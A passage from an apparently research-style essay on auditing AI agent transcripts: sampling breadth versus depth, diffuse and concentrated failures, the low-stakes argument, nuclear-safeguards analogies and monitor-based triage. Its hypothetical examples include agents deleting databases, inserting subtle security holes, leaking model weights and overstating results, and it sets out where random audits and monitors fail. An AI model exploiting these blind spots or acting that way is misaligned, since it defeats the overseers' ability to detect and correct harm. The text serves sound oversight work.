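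Missed diagnoses have a smaller effect than that, but they still increase the number of audits needed. At the 25% failure rate, a 99% chance of recognising at least one failure would take 21 audits if audits recognised 80% of real failures, and 35 if they recognised half.

### Estimating how common failures are

Measuring a failure rate takes many more cases than detecting that it isn't zero. To estimate a 1% prevalence to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, perfect reviewers need about 1,520 cases. Reviewers who search each case for 26 minutes need about 2,650, which takes about 1,800 hours, or 18 weeks of the running example's budget. The best search time is the same as before, because at low prevalence the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the reviewers find.

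More cases reduce only the random part of the error. If reviewers find 40% of failures and the team believes they find 58%, its estimate will be about 30% too low whether they review 100 cases or 100,000. Vets correct for this when they know what share of cases their test catches. In *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection*, a rapid test that caught about half of scrapie cases had given a rate of 0.5% on a farm, so the researchers assumed a true rate of 1% when planning their next sample.

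A team can measure its own detection rate by planting known failures among the transcripts. Reviewing fifty planted cases at 41 minutes each would take 34 hours and give an estimate of the rate with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 7 percentage points. That seems a good use of a third of one week's review time, since every later estimate depends on the detection rate. But real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, and this test can't measure how much harder.

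So far each transcript has either contained a failure or not. Often an agent breaks a rule in some of its actions and follows it in others, and the team wants to know the overall share of actions that break the rule. It then has to decide how many transcripts to open and how many actions to check in each, a design known as two-stage sampling. If reviewers open n random transcripts and check m random actions in each, the variance of their estimate is

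σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

The first term comes from differences between transcripts. Some agents break the rule often and others hardly ever, so the sample may include too many of either. The second term comes from noise within a transcript, because a few actions give only a rough idea of how that agent behaved throughout. Checking more actions per transcript shrinks only the second term. Opening more transcripts shrinks both, but each new transcript needs setup.

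Let c₁ be the cost of opening a transcript and c₂ the cost of one check, so that a budget B pays for n = B/(c₁ + mc₂) transcripts. Putting this into the variance and multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. One is σ_b²c₂m, which rises with m, and the other is σ_w²c₁/m, which falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the classical formula for the best number of checks per case:

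m = √[(σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c₁/c₂)].

Depth is worthwhile when setup takes a long time compared with a check and a single check is a poor guide to the whole case, but not when cases differ greatly from one another. The best depth doesn't depend on the total review budget, and neither did the best search time.

Suppose setup takes 15 minutes, each check takes five, and agents break the rule in 10% of their actions. The table shows the standard error after 100 hours if differences between transcripts account for a tenth of the total variance, and if they account for half.

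| Checks per transcript | Transcripts opened | Standard error, transcripts similar | Standard error, transcripts very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 240 | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 150 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 52 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |

The formula gives about five checks per transcript when transcripts are similar and about two when they are very different. A team that always made 20 checks per transcript would know each of its 52 transcripts well, but if the transcripts were very different, its estimate would have nearly twice the error of an estimate based on two checks per transcript.

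### A test on computer-aided design

*DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on language models that write programs for mechanical parts. A program for a mounting bracket, for example, should still produce a valid bracket after an engineer changes its length or the spacing of its holes. A program can fail after some of these edits and not others, so running more checks on each one tells us more about it, but a fixed budget then covers fewer programs.

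The main experiment used 72 tasks and five language models. Each model wrote five programs per task, and software checked every program under 16 edits, giving 28,800 results. The researchers used these results to simulate smaller audits on 48 of the tasks and compared each audit's estimate with the true failure rate. Every simulated audit had the same budget, equivalent to 1,024 edit checks.

Increasing the checks per program from four to 16 raised the mean squared estimation error by 69% for GPT-4.1 mini but cut it by 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

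Costs explain much of the difference. Generating a program with GPT-4.1 mini cost about as much as a single check, so quadrupling the checks multiplied the cost per program by about three and a half, and the number of programs fell from 184 to 48. Generating a program with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost as much as 16 checks, so quadrupling the checks raised the cost per program by only about half, and the number fell from 46 to 30. Gemini's programs also varied about three times as much from edit to edit, which made four checks a less reliable guide to each program.

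For GPT-4.1 mini, both audits covered nearly all of the 48 tasks. The deeper audit did worse because it saw one program per task instead of four, and the same model can write a good program on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The gap is probably a little exaggerated, because the deeper audit ran out of tasks and left about a tenth of its budget unused.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a team could predict if the error would rise or fall. They estimated variances and costs on a separate set of tasks, then predicted for each model whether going from four checks to eight and from eight to 16 would help. Nine of the ten predictions were right, and the one mistake was for a model where the choice made almost no difference. In a second set of design tasks, with new estimates, all ten predictions were right.

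Knowing the direction did not improve the audits on average, though. Running sixteen checks on every program gave a slightly lower mean error across the five models than tailoring the depth to each model. Fully calibrating the depths also took between two and almost six times the resources of the audit it was meant to improve. A developer that repeats the same audit every week might find this worthwhile, but a one-off audit would do better with a sensible fixed depth.

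The general result should carry over to human reviewers better than its numbers. For a reviewer, the work of understanding a case corresponds to generating a program in the experiment. Reviewers who need hours to understand a case should therefore check more of it before moving on than reviewers who need minutes. A team also learns less from reviewing several transcripts from the same task than from reviewing the same number from different tasks. When Yang and colleagues treated programs from the same task as independent, their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 87% of the time for one model.

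Human reviewers differ from the software in ways that affect the calculation. The software ran checks from a fixed list of 16, and after the last one there was nothing more to learn about that program. A transcript has no such list, and a good reviewer follows leads. This helps find failures but makes estimates of how common they are unreliable, because the reviewer spends the most time where things look worst. A team that wants to estimate the failure rate needs reviewers to check randomly selected actions.

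Two experts checked 800 of the software's verdicts, and after weighting, between 96% and 100% were correct for each model. Even so, the software understated one model's failure rate by almost four percentage points. Human reviewers will probably miss more failures, and some will be stricter than others. If a strict reviewer reads one week's transcripts and a lenient one reads the next week's, the failure rate will appear to fall even if nothing has changed. Assigning transcripts to reviewers at random avoids this.

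### Picking the best or worst of many candidates

Sometimes a team must pick one of several candidates, such as the safest of 20 model versions to release or the most dangerous to investigate first. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of samples for a choice like this.

In the model, each option has an unknown chance of success, and each sample of an option either succeeds or fails. The decision maker knows how good options tend to be in general but nothing about any particular one. They must allocate all their samples before seeing any results, then pick the option that looks best. They aim to maximize the chosen option's chance of success.

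When the options' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a decision maker with up to five samples should use each on a different option. With more than five, the best strategy changes abruptly, and the number of options to try grows only with the square root of the number of samples. With 100 samples, the decision maker should take ten from each of ten options and ignore the rest. The option they choose then succeeds 87% of the time on average. Taking one sample from each of 100 options gives only 67%, because about half of them produce a success and there is no way to tell which of those is best. Taking fifty samples from each of two options gives 66%, because both may be mediocre.

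The turning point depends on how common good options are. It is three samples when most options are good and about ten when most are bad, and it rises steeply as good options become very rare. If results arrive in stages, the best plan is to sample many options first and then concentrate on those that did well, but the fixed square-root plan earns a reward within 9% of the best plan's.

Trying every option once is best at small budgets partly because a sample can't be split. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) treats sampling time as continuous, which is closer to how review hours work. In that model, when time is short, it is best to divide it among exactly five options, regardless of how good options tend to be.

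People come fairly close to the best plan without being taught it. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, 126 participants received between 2 and 32 coins per round, spent them on single apricots from suppliers of unknown quality, and then bought 100 apricots from one supplier. With few coins, they tried almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With more coins, they concentrated on a smaller share of suppliers, though they shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. They also spread their coins too evenly over the suppliers they chose, and ended up with about 3.5% fewer good apricots than the best plan would have given them.

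Participants in the apricot experiment did worst when good suppliers were rare. They sampled too few suppliers, each in too much depth, and lost about 9%. Reviewers looking for rare failures might likewise tend to stay too long with the cases they have already opened, but choosing apricots is very different from reading transcripts, and the experiment involved no setup time.

This kind of choice differs from an ordinary audit because only the chosen option counts. A buyer who has found one excellent supplier gains nothing from finding a second. An audit team gains something from each failure it finds in another transcript, so the value of its reviews adds up across cases. The best time per case therefore stays the same as an audit budget grows, whereas the best number of samples per candidate keeps rising.

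A failing transcript also doesn't need to be compared with the others, since one confirmed leak of customer data is a failure even if a worse leak exists elsewhere. The square-root rule is useful only when the team has to rank candidates. For example, it might have 100 tests with which to find the most dangerous of many model versions. If high failure rates are common, running about ten tests on each of ten versions is reasonable. If they are rare, the team should test more versions, with fewer tests on each.

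## Diffuse and concentrated failures

The calculations so far treat all failures as equally harmful, but one transcript may contain a badly worded email and another the deletion of a company's only backup. Whether a random sample can protect against harm depends largely on how that harm is spread across transcripts.

### Spread, harm and visibility

*Diffuse failures* are spread over many cases, each causing a small part of the total harm. *Concentrated failures* occur in only one or a few cases, any one of which can cause most of the harm. If r cases fail and each causes harm h, the total harm is rh, so for a given total, the harm per case falls as the number of failing cases rises.

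How many cases count as "many" depends on how much the team reads. If reviewers read a random fraction f of all cases and recognise a failure with probability d, they catch each failing case with probability fd and miss all r failing cases with probability of about (1 − fd)^r. In the running example, the 147 reviews cover 1.47% of the week's transcripts and reviewers recognise 58% of the failures they read, so fd is about 0.85%. The team has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure if about 350 transcripts fail, but only a 5% chance if six do. For this team, 350 failing transcripts a week are clearly diffuse and six are clearly concentrated. A team with a tenth of the hours would need about 3,500 failing transcripts for a 95% chance.

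Visibility is how quickly a reviewer would recognise the failure in a case they have already opened, which the detection curve describes. Diffuse and concentrated failures can each be subtle or glaring.

| | Easy to see in the transcript | Hard to see in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Many transcripts, little harm in each | Agents skip a required test, and the log shows it | Agents slightly overstate how well their code works |
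| One transcript, great harm | An agent deletes a customer database | An agent adds a one-line security hole to a large code change |

Failures can also be diffuse while their harm is concentrated, as when 500 transcripts fail but one of them does 90% of the harm. Random reviews will find some of the 500, but they have the usual 0.85% chance of catching the most harmful one. Finding the minor failures would still help if they had the same cause as the major one.

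### The low-stakes argument

In AI safety, the distinction goes back at least to *Low stakes alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and developers can collect new data and retrain the system in much less time than that. A situation is not low-stakes if, for example, the AI system can quickly seize resources from people or corrupt its own training.

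Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing rare disasters. When stakes are low, developers can train a model on the decisions that come up, without foreseeing the dangerous ones. If the model's tasks change, it may do badly for a while, but retraining will correct it before it does much harm.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the model makes before the developer can retrain it on what has happened, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. Because the limit grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, so the limit on average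 loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

Safety researchers later applied the same thinking to audits. If a developer thoroughly reviews a small random sample of its AI systems' actions, it can still miss harm in two ways. Reviewers may read a harmful action without recognising it, or the harm may come from so few actions, or within so short a time, that nobody reads one before it is too late. Better reviewing solves only the first problem. If reviewers can recognise harm, random audits should be enough for diffuse failures, because the sample will contain some harmful actions and the harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to correct the system in time.

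In the running example, reviewers catch each failing transcript with a probability of 0.85%, so an average of about 118 transcripts fail up to and including the first one they catch, regardless of prevalence. The agents produce 118 failures in less than two days at 5% prevalence and in about 12 weeks at 0.1%. If each failure costs $100, the developer loses about $12,000 by the first catch, which it can probably afford, but it can't afford the loss if each failure costs $10 million.

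Each step of the argument can fail, though.

A sample may contain failures that reviewers can't recognise. Christiano says that a low-stakes world could still be very risky, because even if every big change had to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, things could go badly wrong if people didn't understand the pieces. His formal argument begins by assuming that developers can measure exactly how good or bad each decision is, but he acknowledges that they can't, since the consequences may take years to appear.

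Harm may also build up quickly even when each case does little. The agents in the example complete about 60 transcripts an hour. If an update makes them all start failing at once, they will complete about 40 more failing transcripts in the 41 minutes a reviewer spends on one. If reviewers read each week's sample the following week, the agents may complete more than 10,000 before review begins. These failures are spread over thousands of cases but concentrated in time, and a larger sample would barely help.

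Correction may also come late. After a catch, the team still has to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works. At 5% prevalence, each week of this work adds 500 failures, more than four times the 118 that occur up to the first catch. A team that finds common failures easily but fixes them slowly would therefore benefit more from faster fixes than from reading more transcripts. The fix may also be too narrow, for example if retraining teaches the model to avoid only the kind of failure that reviewers found.

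Still, the argument seems broadly right for failures that are common, recognisable and minor. A developer whose agents often write sloppy code can expect random reviews to reveal this, and can put up with some sloppy code in the meantime.

### Why one missed failure can be final

Consider two developers, each losing $500,000 a week. One loses $1,000 in each of 500 transcripts, and the other loses the full $500,000 in a single transcript. With 147 random reviews a week, the first developer will almost certainly discover the problem from the first week's transcripts, after losing about $500,000. The second has a 0.85% chance of discovering it each week, so discovery takes about 118 weeks on average, by which time the developer has lost about $59 million.

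Even this comparison overstates how well random audits work, because it gives the second developer 118 chances to catch a failure, and some failures happen only once. For example, an agent might publish the developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The first mistake then does all the damage, so the developer can't rely on learning from early mistakes, as the low-stakes argument does.

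Even if a random sample happens to include the harmful action, the review may not help, because it comes after the agent has acted, too late to undo the harm. Reviewing every action beforehand would make agents very slow, so developers usually limit what agents can do and run cheap monitors on every case.

### What 147 reviews can find

If 5% of the week's 10,000 transcripts fail, 147 random reviews have about a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only one transcript fails, the chance is about 0.85%, and doubling the budget would raise it to 1.7%. Giving every transcript a 26-minute search would take about 6,800 hours a week, which is 68 times the team's budget. Reviewers would still miss the failure 42% of the time.

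If failures take a reviewer ten times as long to find, an average of five hours instead of half an hour, the detection curve becomes 1 − e^(−0.2t). The best-depth rule then gives a search time of about an hour and a half, which leaves the team time for only 57 reviews. At 5% prevalence, these have a 53% chance of catching at least one failure, compared with 45% for the 147 shorter reviews.

| Failures in the week | 147 reviews, 26-minute search | 57 reviews, 90-minute search |
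|---|---|---|
| 500, easy to see | 99% | 94% |
| 500, ten times harder to see | 45% | 53% |
| 1, easy to see | 0.85% | 0.54% |
| 1, ten times harder to see | 0.12% | 0.15% |

Whether random sampling works depends on how many transcripts fail. Both plans have a reasonable chance of finding a failure when 500 transcripts fail, but neither does when only one fails. In both cases, shorter reviews are better when failures are easy to see, and longer ones are better when failures are hard to see.

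With random sampling, reading each transcript more carefully is the wrong response to a rare and serious danger, unless the danger is also hard to see. Longer reviews cut the chance of catching a single visible failure from 0.85% to 0.54%, because the team opens fewer transcripts.

### How nuclear inspectors combine breadth and depth

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Plant operators declare how much material each container or other item holds, and inspectors verify some of these declarations. Someone could steal a given amount by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from each of many, so inspectors have to plan for both concentrated and diffuse losses.

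The IAEA's glossary (2022) defines three kinds of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some fraction of the material remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

The smaller the loss per item, the more precise the measurement has to be. An inspector can find a gross defect with a crude check, such as tipping a container to judge whether its weight is about right. For partial defects, inspectors may weigh items or measure their radiation. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, these radiation measurements have an uncertainty of 1–10%, while the laboratory methods for bias defects have an uncertainty of 0.1–1%. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2016) describes the work that laboratory testing requires for a barrel of uranium oxide. Inspectors choose a barrel at random and weigh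 it with a specialised device. The operator then takes gram-sized samples while an inspector watches, and the samples are weighed before they go to a laboratory.

A manual by the IAEA (1982) shows how many items inspectors need to check. In its example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items that hold 20 kg of uranium each, as well as several other groups of items. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. If r out of N items are defective and inspectors check n at random, they miss every defective item with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable chance of a miss, gives

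n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

A thief who empties whole items needs only 75 of them to remove 1,500 kg, so inspectors have to check 470. If the quick check can't detect a loss of less than a fifth of an item's contents, the thief could instead take almost 4 kg from each of 375 items. Inspectors need a more precise measurement to find this, but they have to measure only 96 items because more of them are defective. The thief could also take a very small amount from many items. Inspectors detect that by combining precise measurements from the whole plant, and about 40 are enough.

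| Loss per item | Items affected | Method | Items to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 kg | 75 | Quick check | 470 |
| About 4 kg | 375 | Precise measurement | 96 |
| A very small amount | Up to all of them | Precise measurements, combined | About 40 in the whole plant |

The inspectors therefore use breadth against concentrated losses and depth against diffuse ones. This is feasible because a thief who takes more from each item leaves a more obvious gap, so the rarest defects are also the easiest to see. AI failures don't follow this pattern. A one-line security hole in a single transcript is both rare and hard to see, like an empty container that weighs as much as a full one. Inspectors would need about 470 precise measurements to find such a container if there were 75 of them, and 11,400 if there were only one.

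#### Sampling in proportion to possible harm

The inspectors check a larger share of the items that hold more material. In the manual's example, they check about one in 26 of the 20 kg items, one in 100 of the 5 kg items, and one in 900 of those that hold less than half a kilogram.

With these sampling rates, the overall chance of detection stays at about 95% however the loss is divided among the groups. In one scenario, a thief takes 400 kg from one group, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. The chances of missing each loss are 45%, 14% and 81%, but the chance of missing all three is 4.9%.

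A team reviewing AI transcripts could do something similar, judging possible harm by what each agent is able to do. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts come from agents that could do ten times as much harm as the others, perhaps because they can make payments. Sampling in proportion to possible harm would give these transcripts 77 of the 147 reviews instead of about 15. The chance of catching a single failure among them would rise from 0.85% to about 4.5% with no extra hours of review, but the team would still be very likely to miss it.

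The team would first have to decide how much harm is too much. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA plans its samples around the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defective items together make up a significant quantity of nuclear material. AI failures have no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity.

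The harm an AI agent could do is also much harder to estimate than the weight of a drum. Even in nuclear plants, assuming that all items in a group are alike causes some difficulty. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that if items hold different amounts, the number a thief must empty varies, and so does the sample size inspectors need. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested a related assumption, that all defects are equal, and found that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements was considerably more complex than it suggests. AI developers should therefore treat sample sizes calculated this way as rough guides.

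#### Finding losses too small to see in any one item

Combining measurements can reveal a loss that no single measurement would. Burr and colleagues (2016) describe two tests. One compares the operator's figure with the inspector's for each item and raises an alarm if any difference is too large. The other averages the differences over all the items measured.

Suppose 0.6% of the material is missing from every item, and each measurement has a random error of 1%. If an alarm requires a difference of three standard errors, a single item has less than a 1% chance of raising one. Testing 40 items one by one gives about a 28% chance of at least one alarm. The average of 40 measurements has a standard error of 0.16%, so a test on the average has about a 79% chance of raising an alarm. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* says that the IAEA's plans assume item-by-item tests but that a test on the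 combined difference is better at detecting bias defects. It examines whether inspectors who used both tests could check fewer items.

The same method could reveal a small, consistent exaggeration in AI research. If agents overstate the accuracy of their models by 0.6 percentage points, and results normally vary by one point from run to run, a single rerun won't show that anything is wrong, but the average difference over 40 reruns probably will.

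Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the measurements share. In the fuel plant example, these shared errors have a standard deviation of about 296 kg. At a 5% false alarm rate, this test therefore can't give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting a loss of less than about 970 kg, however many items they measure. Similarly, if every rerun uses the same faulty test set, more reruns will only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

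### Failures clustered in one agent or environment

Failures often share a cause, such as a broken tool or a badly written instruction, so many of them occur in the same place. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 100 software environments, 100 from each, and every transcript from just one environment fails. Overall prevalence is then 1%.

If reviewers draw 147 transcripts at random from the full list, clustering makes no difference, and they have the usual 57% chance of catching at least one failure. Reading one or two transcripts from every environment raises the chance to about 69%. A random draw includes no transcripts from the bad environment about 23% of the time.

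A reviewer who has understood one transcript in an environment needs less setup time for the next, so a team can do more reviews by concentrating on a few environments. If setup falls from 15 minutes to five after the first transcript in each environment, a team that covers only ten environments can do about 190 reviews a week instead of 147, but its chance of catching a failure falls to about 10%. Plant-health inspectors face a similar difficulty with pests that gather in some parts of a shipment. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, has a separate method for calculating sample sizes when pests are clustered.

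Clustering becomes useful once reviewers have found a failure. The team could then review five more transcripts from the same environment, which takes about three and a half hours. If all transcripts from that environment fail, the team has a 99% chance of catching at least one more failure. If only 1% fail, as elsewhere, the chance is about 3%. A second catch is therefore strong evidence of a local problem, which the team may be able to fix without changing anything else. The IAEA glossary includes a similar plan, in which inspectors take more samples after identifying a defect.

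A cluster may also be too small for random reviews to find. If only 20 transcripts come from the bad environment, the chance of catching any is about 16%, even though they all fail. The average failure rate across all environments would barely change, so a team that looked only at the average could conclude that everything was fine.

### Failures visible only across several cases

Some failures can't be seen in any single transcript. For example, one agent might remove a security check from a program because another part of the program already performs it. In a different task, a second agent might remove the check from that other part for the same reason. Each change is sensible by itself, but together they leave the program without the check.

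A random sample of 147 out of 10,000 has about a one in 4,700 chance of including both transcripts. Even if it included both, different people might read them. Comparing every pair of transcripts in the sample would take more than 10,000 comparisons, or about 180 hours at one minute each.

Spreading such failures over many cases helps reviewers much less than usual. Suppose there are 500 harmful pairs, which together make up 10% of all transcripts. If each of those transcripts contained a visible failure, the team would almost certainly catch one. But the chance that its sample contains both halves of at least one pair is only about 10%. Random sampling works badly here even though the failures are diffuse, because reviewers sample single transcripts and each failure spans two.

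Making each case larger improves the odds of finding a harmful pair. Suppose the transcripts fall into 500 groups of 20, each covering one component of a program. Reading a whole group takes nearly nine hours, even with only one setup, so the team can read about 11 groups a week. If both halves of a harmful pair are in the same group, the team has a 2.2% chance of reading them, about a hundred times as high as before. The reviewer must still notice how the two changes interact, and pairs split between groups remain almost impossible to find.

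Larger cases also make the team worse at finding clustered failures. If all 20 transcripts in one group contain an ordinary, visible failure, reviewing 147 transcripts separately has a 16% chance of catching one, while reading 11 whole groups has a 2.2% chance of including that group. A team would probably do better to review most transcripts separately and read only an occasional group in full, unless it has reason to expect harmful interactions.

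Reviewers don't need to read matching transcripts when the failure is a pattern rather than an interaction between particular cases. Suppose an agent that should recommend its developer's products half the time recommends them 60% of the time. No single recommendation is evidence of bias, but a 5% significance test on a random sample of 147 would detect the shift about two-thirds of the time. If software can do the counting, the team can check all the recommendations and use its experts' time to find out why the shift occurred.

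## Triage: cheap monitors that choose which cases people examine

When a team uses a monitor to choose which transcripts its experts open, the team's choice of score threshold sets both breadth and depth. The threshold determines how many transcripts the monitor flags, and dividing the 100 hours by that number gives the time for each.

### How a threshold sets the depth of review

Suppose 20 of the week's 10,000 transcripts contain a failure. The table compares three thresholds for the same monitor. Reviewers spend equal time on every flagged transcript, including 15 minutes of setup, and their chance of finding a failure follows the example's detection curve.

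| | Loose threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures flagged | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Share of sound transcripts flagged | 2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Transcripts flagged | 216 | 94 | 30 |
| Failures among them | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Time per transcript, with setup | 28 minutes | 64 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Chance of recognising a failure | 35% | 80% | 99.8% |
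| Failures confirmed per week | 5.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Random review of 147 transcripts would confirm about 0.17 failures a week, so even the loose threshold does more than 30 times as well.

Reviewers confirm the most failures with the middle threshold. Moving to it from the strict one adds 64 transcripts, four of which contain failures. Each transcript gets about one hour instead of more than three, but most of the lost time added little, since two hours of search already find 98% of failures. Reviewers gain 3.2 failures from the new transcripts and lose 1.9 from the old ones. Moving on to the loose threshold adds 122 transcripts and only two more failures. Setup then takes more than half of each review, so reviewers gain 0.7 failures and lose 6.4. If a team has to use the loose threshold, reviewing a random 147 of the 216 flagged transcripts for 41 minutes each would confirm 6.3 failures,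 more than reviewing all of them.

The best threshold can change with the budget. With 50 hours, reviewers confirm 9.4 failures using the strict threshold and 6.0 using the middle one. The loose threshold leaves them less than 14 minutes per flag, which is not enough to finish setup. With 300 hours, the loose threshold does slightly better than the middle one, with 14.4 confirmed failures against 14.0. In random review, the best time per case was the same for any budget because each extra case was as promising as the last. With a monitor, each extra case is less suspicious than the ones before it, so a team that gains hours should both open more cases and search each one longer.

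The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common failures are. Before the monitor runs, the odds that a transcript contains a failure are 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of the monitor's catch rate to its false alarm rate. At the loose threshold the ratio is 40, which gives odds of 40 to 499, or a 7% chance that a flag is correct. The chance is 15% at the middle threshold and 33% at the strict one.

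If failures were ten times rarer, the loose threshold would still flag 202 transcripts a week, and fewer than two would contain a failure. Rarer failures barely reduce the reviewers' workload, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. If failures were five times as common, at 1% of transcripts, the strict threshold would do best, because it would flag enough transcripts to fill the reviewers' hours. Reviewers would confirm 45 failures a week with it and 40 with the middle threshold.

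A team also needs a large test to tell which false alarm rate its monitor has. In a trial on 500 transcripts with nothing wrong in them, the strict threshold would produce one false alarm on average and the middle threshold would produce four. Chance could easily hide that difference.

### Dividing hours among unequally suspicious cases

Reviewers who spend equal time on every flagged transcript waste some of the monitor's information, because a transcript that scores far above the threshold deserves more attention than one that barely reaches it. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on hunting submarines in the Second World War, studied how to divide search effort among places that are more or less likely to hold the target. Lawrence Stone later developed the general theory, and their approach can also be used to divide review time among transcripts.

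Let p be the chance that a case contains a failure, given its score, and let λ be the speed of detection, so that t hours of search succeed with probability 1 − e^(−λt) if a failure is present. In the running example, λ is 2. Leaving setup aside for now, the expected number of failures found in a case is p(1 − e^(−λt)), and after t hours it is rising at a rate of

pλe^(−λt)

per hour. If this rate is higher for one case than for another, the team can find more failures by moving a minute from the second case to the first. The best division therefore makes the rate the same in every case that gets any time. Call this common rate μ, the value of an hour spent elsewhere. Setting pλe^(−λt) = μ and solving for t gives

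t = (1/λ) ln(pλ/μ).

When pλ is less than μ, even the first minute on a case is worth less than a minute spent elsewhere, so the case gets no review time. μ falls as the team's budget of review hours grows.

Search time rises only with the logarithm of suspicion. At λ = 2, a case five times as suspicious as another gets (1/2) ln 5 = 0.80 hours (48 minutes) more, whether the two chances are 50% and 10% or 5% and 1%. The difference is modest because searching without finding anything is evidence that the case is sound, which gradually weakens the reason to keep looking. The logarithm also limits the effect of errors in p. A team that overestimates p by a factor of two spends only 21 minutes too long on the case.

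Setup time makes search time jump at the cut-off. Without setup, a case just above the cut-off would get a few seconds of search. With 15 minutes of setup, a case is worth opening only if its expected finds justify the combined setup and search time. In the running example, any case worth opening gets at least 26 minutes of search, the best search time in random review, and all other cases get none.

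If the team knows how many failures to expect between one threshold and the next, the best plan is to spend 83 minutes searching each of the 30 transcripts above the strict threshold and 33 minutes searching each of the 64 between strict and middle. This confirms 12.0 failures a week, compared with 11.3 when all 94 get equal time. At this point μ is 0.042 failures per hour, and a transcript is worth opening only if its chance of containing a failure is at least about 4.9%. Without setup, the cut-off for the same μ would be 2.1%. The 122 transcripts that only the loose threshold flags have a 1.6% chance each, so they aren't worth opening. Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one doubled the number of failures confirmed, while adjusting the times adds only 7%, so a team should get the threshold roughly right first.

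#### Suspicion is not the only thing that matters

Cases also differ in how much harm they could do and how long their failures take to find. If a failure would do h times the usual harm, the rule uses hp in place of p. A case whose failure would do ten times as much harm as another's therefore gets 69 more minutes of search.

Because the rule maximizes the number of failures found, it has the drawback of favouring those that are easy to find. At the same μ, an ordinary case with a 10% chance of failure gets 47 minutes of search if the failure would take half an hour to find on average. If it would take five hours, the case gets none. Even before counting setup, such a case would need a 21% chance of failure to be worth starting.

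*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a ranking that accounts for such differences with one that doesn't. The test used 720 answers built from public questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and 360 of them contained deliberate errors. One ranking put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other multiplied that risk by the ease of correcting the error and by the error's impact. Each had a budget of 144 reviews, 20% of the answers.

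Both rankings filled the review budget almost entirely with wrong answers. They left 60.5% and 60.0% of the errors unreviewed, and the minimum possible was 60%. But reviews under the risk ranking led to about 43 corrections, compared with 102 under the value ranking. The value ranking caught nearly all the altered numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the source table, but none of the answers that extended a finding beyond its proper scope.

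The value ranking also left more harm unreviewed than the risk ranking, 67% compared with 55%, when Park and colleagues weighted each error by its assumed severity. No people reviewed these answers. A fixed rule decided which errors were correctable, and the researchers set the ease and impact ratings by hand. Raising one set of ratings by 0.2 erased the value ranking's advantage. An audit team that wants to prevent serious harm should therefore be careful about giving priority to easy cases, and could reserve some hours for dangerous cases that are slow to search.

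### How well scores separate failures from sound cases

A real monitor may fall short of the one described so far. Its scores may carry little information, or it may miss the worst failures. Reviewers may misjudge the cases it flags. Its scores may lose their meaning when the agents' behaviour changes, and the monitor itself may be deceptive.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well several signals that take little compute predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Three open language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 numerical questions about company filings. Wang trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to do this. The other signals used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave to its own words or its reply when asked whether its answer was true.

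The table gives the share of errors each signal would catch if people reviewed the 20% of answers it ranked as most suspicious. Random review would catch 20%. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model repeated in all eight further attempts at the question.

| | Model's own true-or-false verdict | Output signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all errors | 37% | 38% | 45% |
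| Llama-3.1-8B, all errors | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all errors | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, confident errors | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident errors | 22% | 22% | 33% |

The probe clearly helps detect confident errors, which a user is least likely to question. Among answers that a model gave consistently, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output signal. Some of that performance may come from features of the text alone, which give some clue to which answers are wrong. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random, untrained weights still scored about 0.63. Using a probe also requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most models that a team reaches through another company's service.

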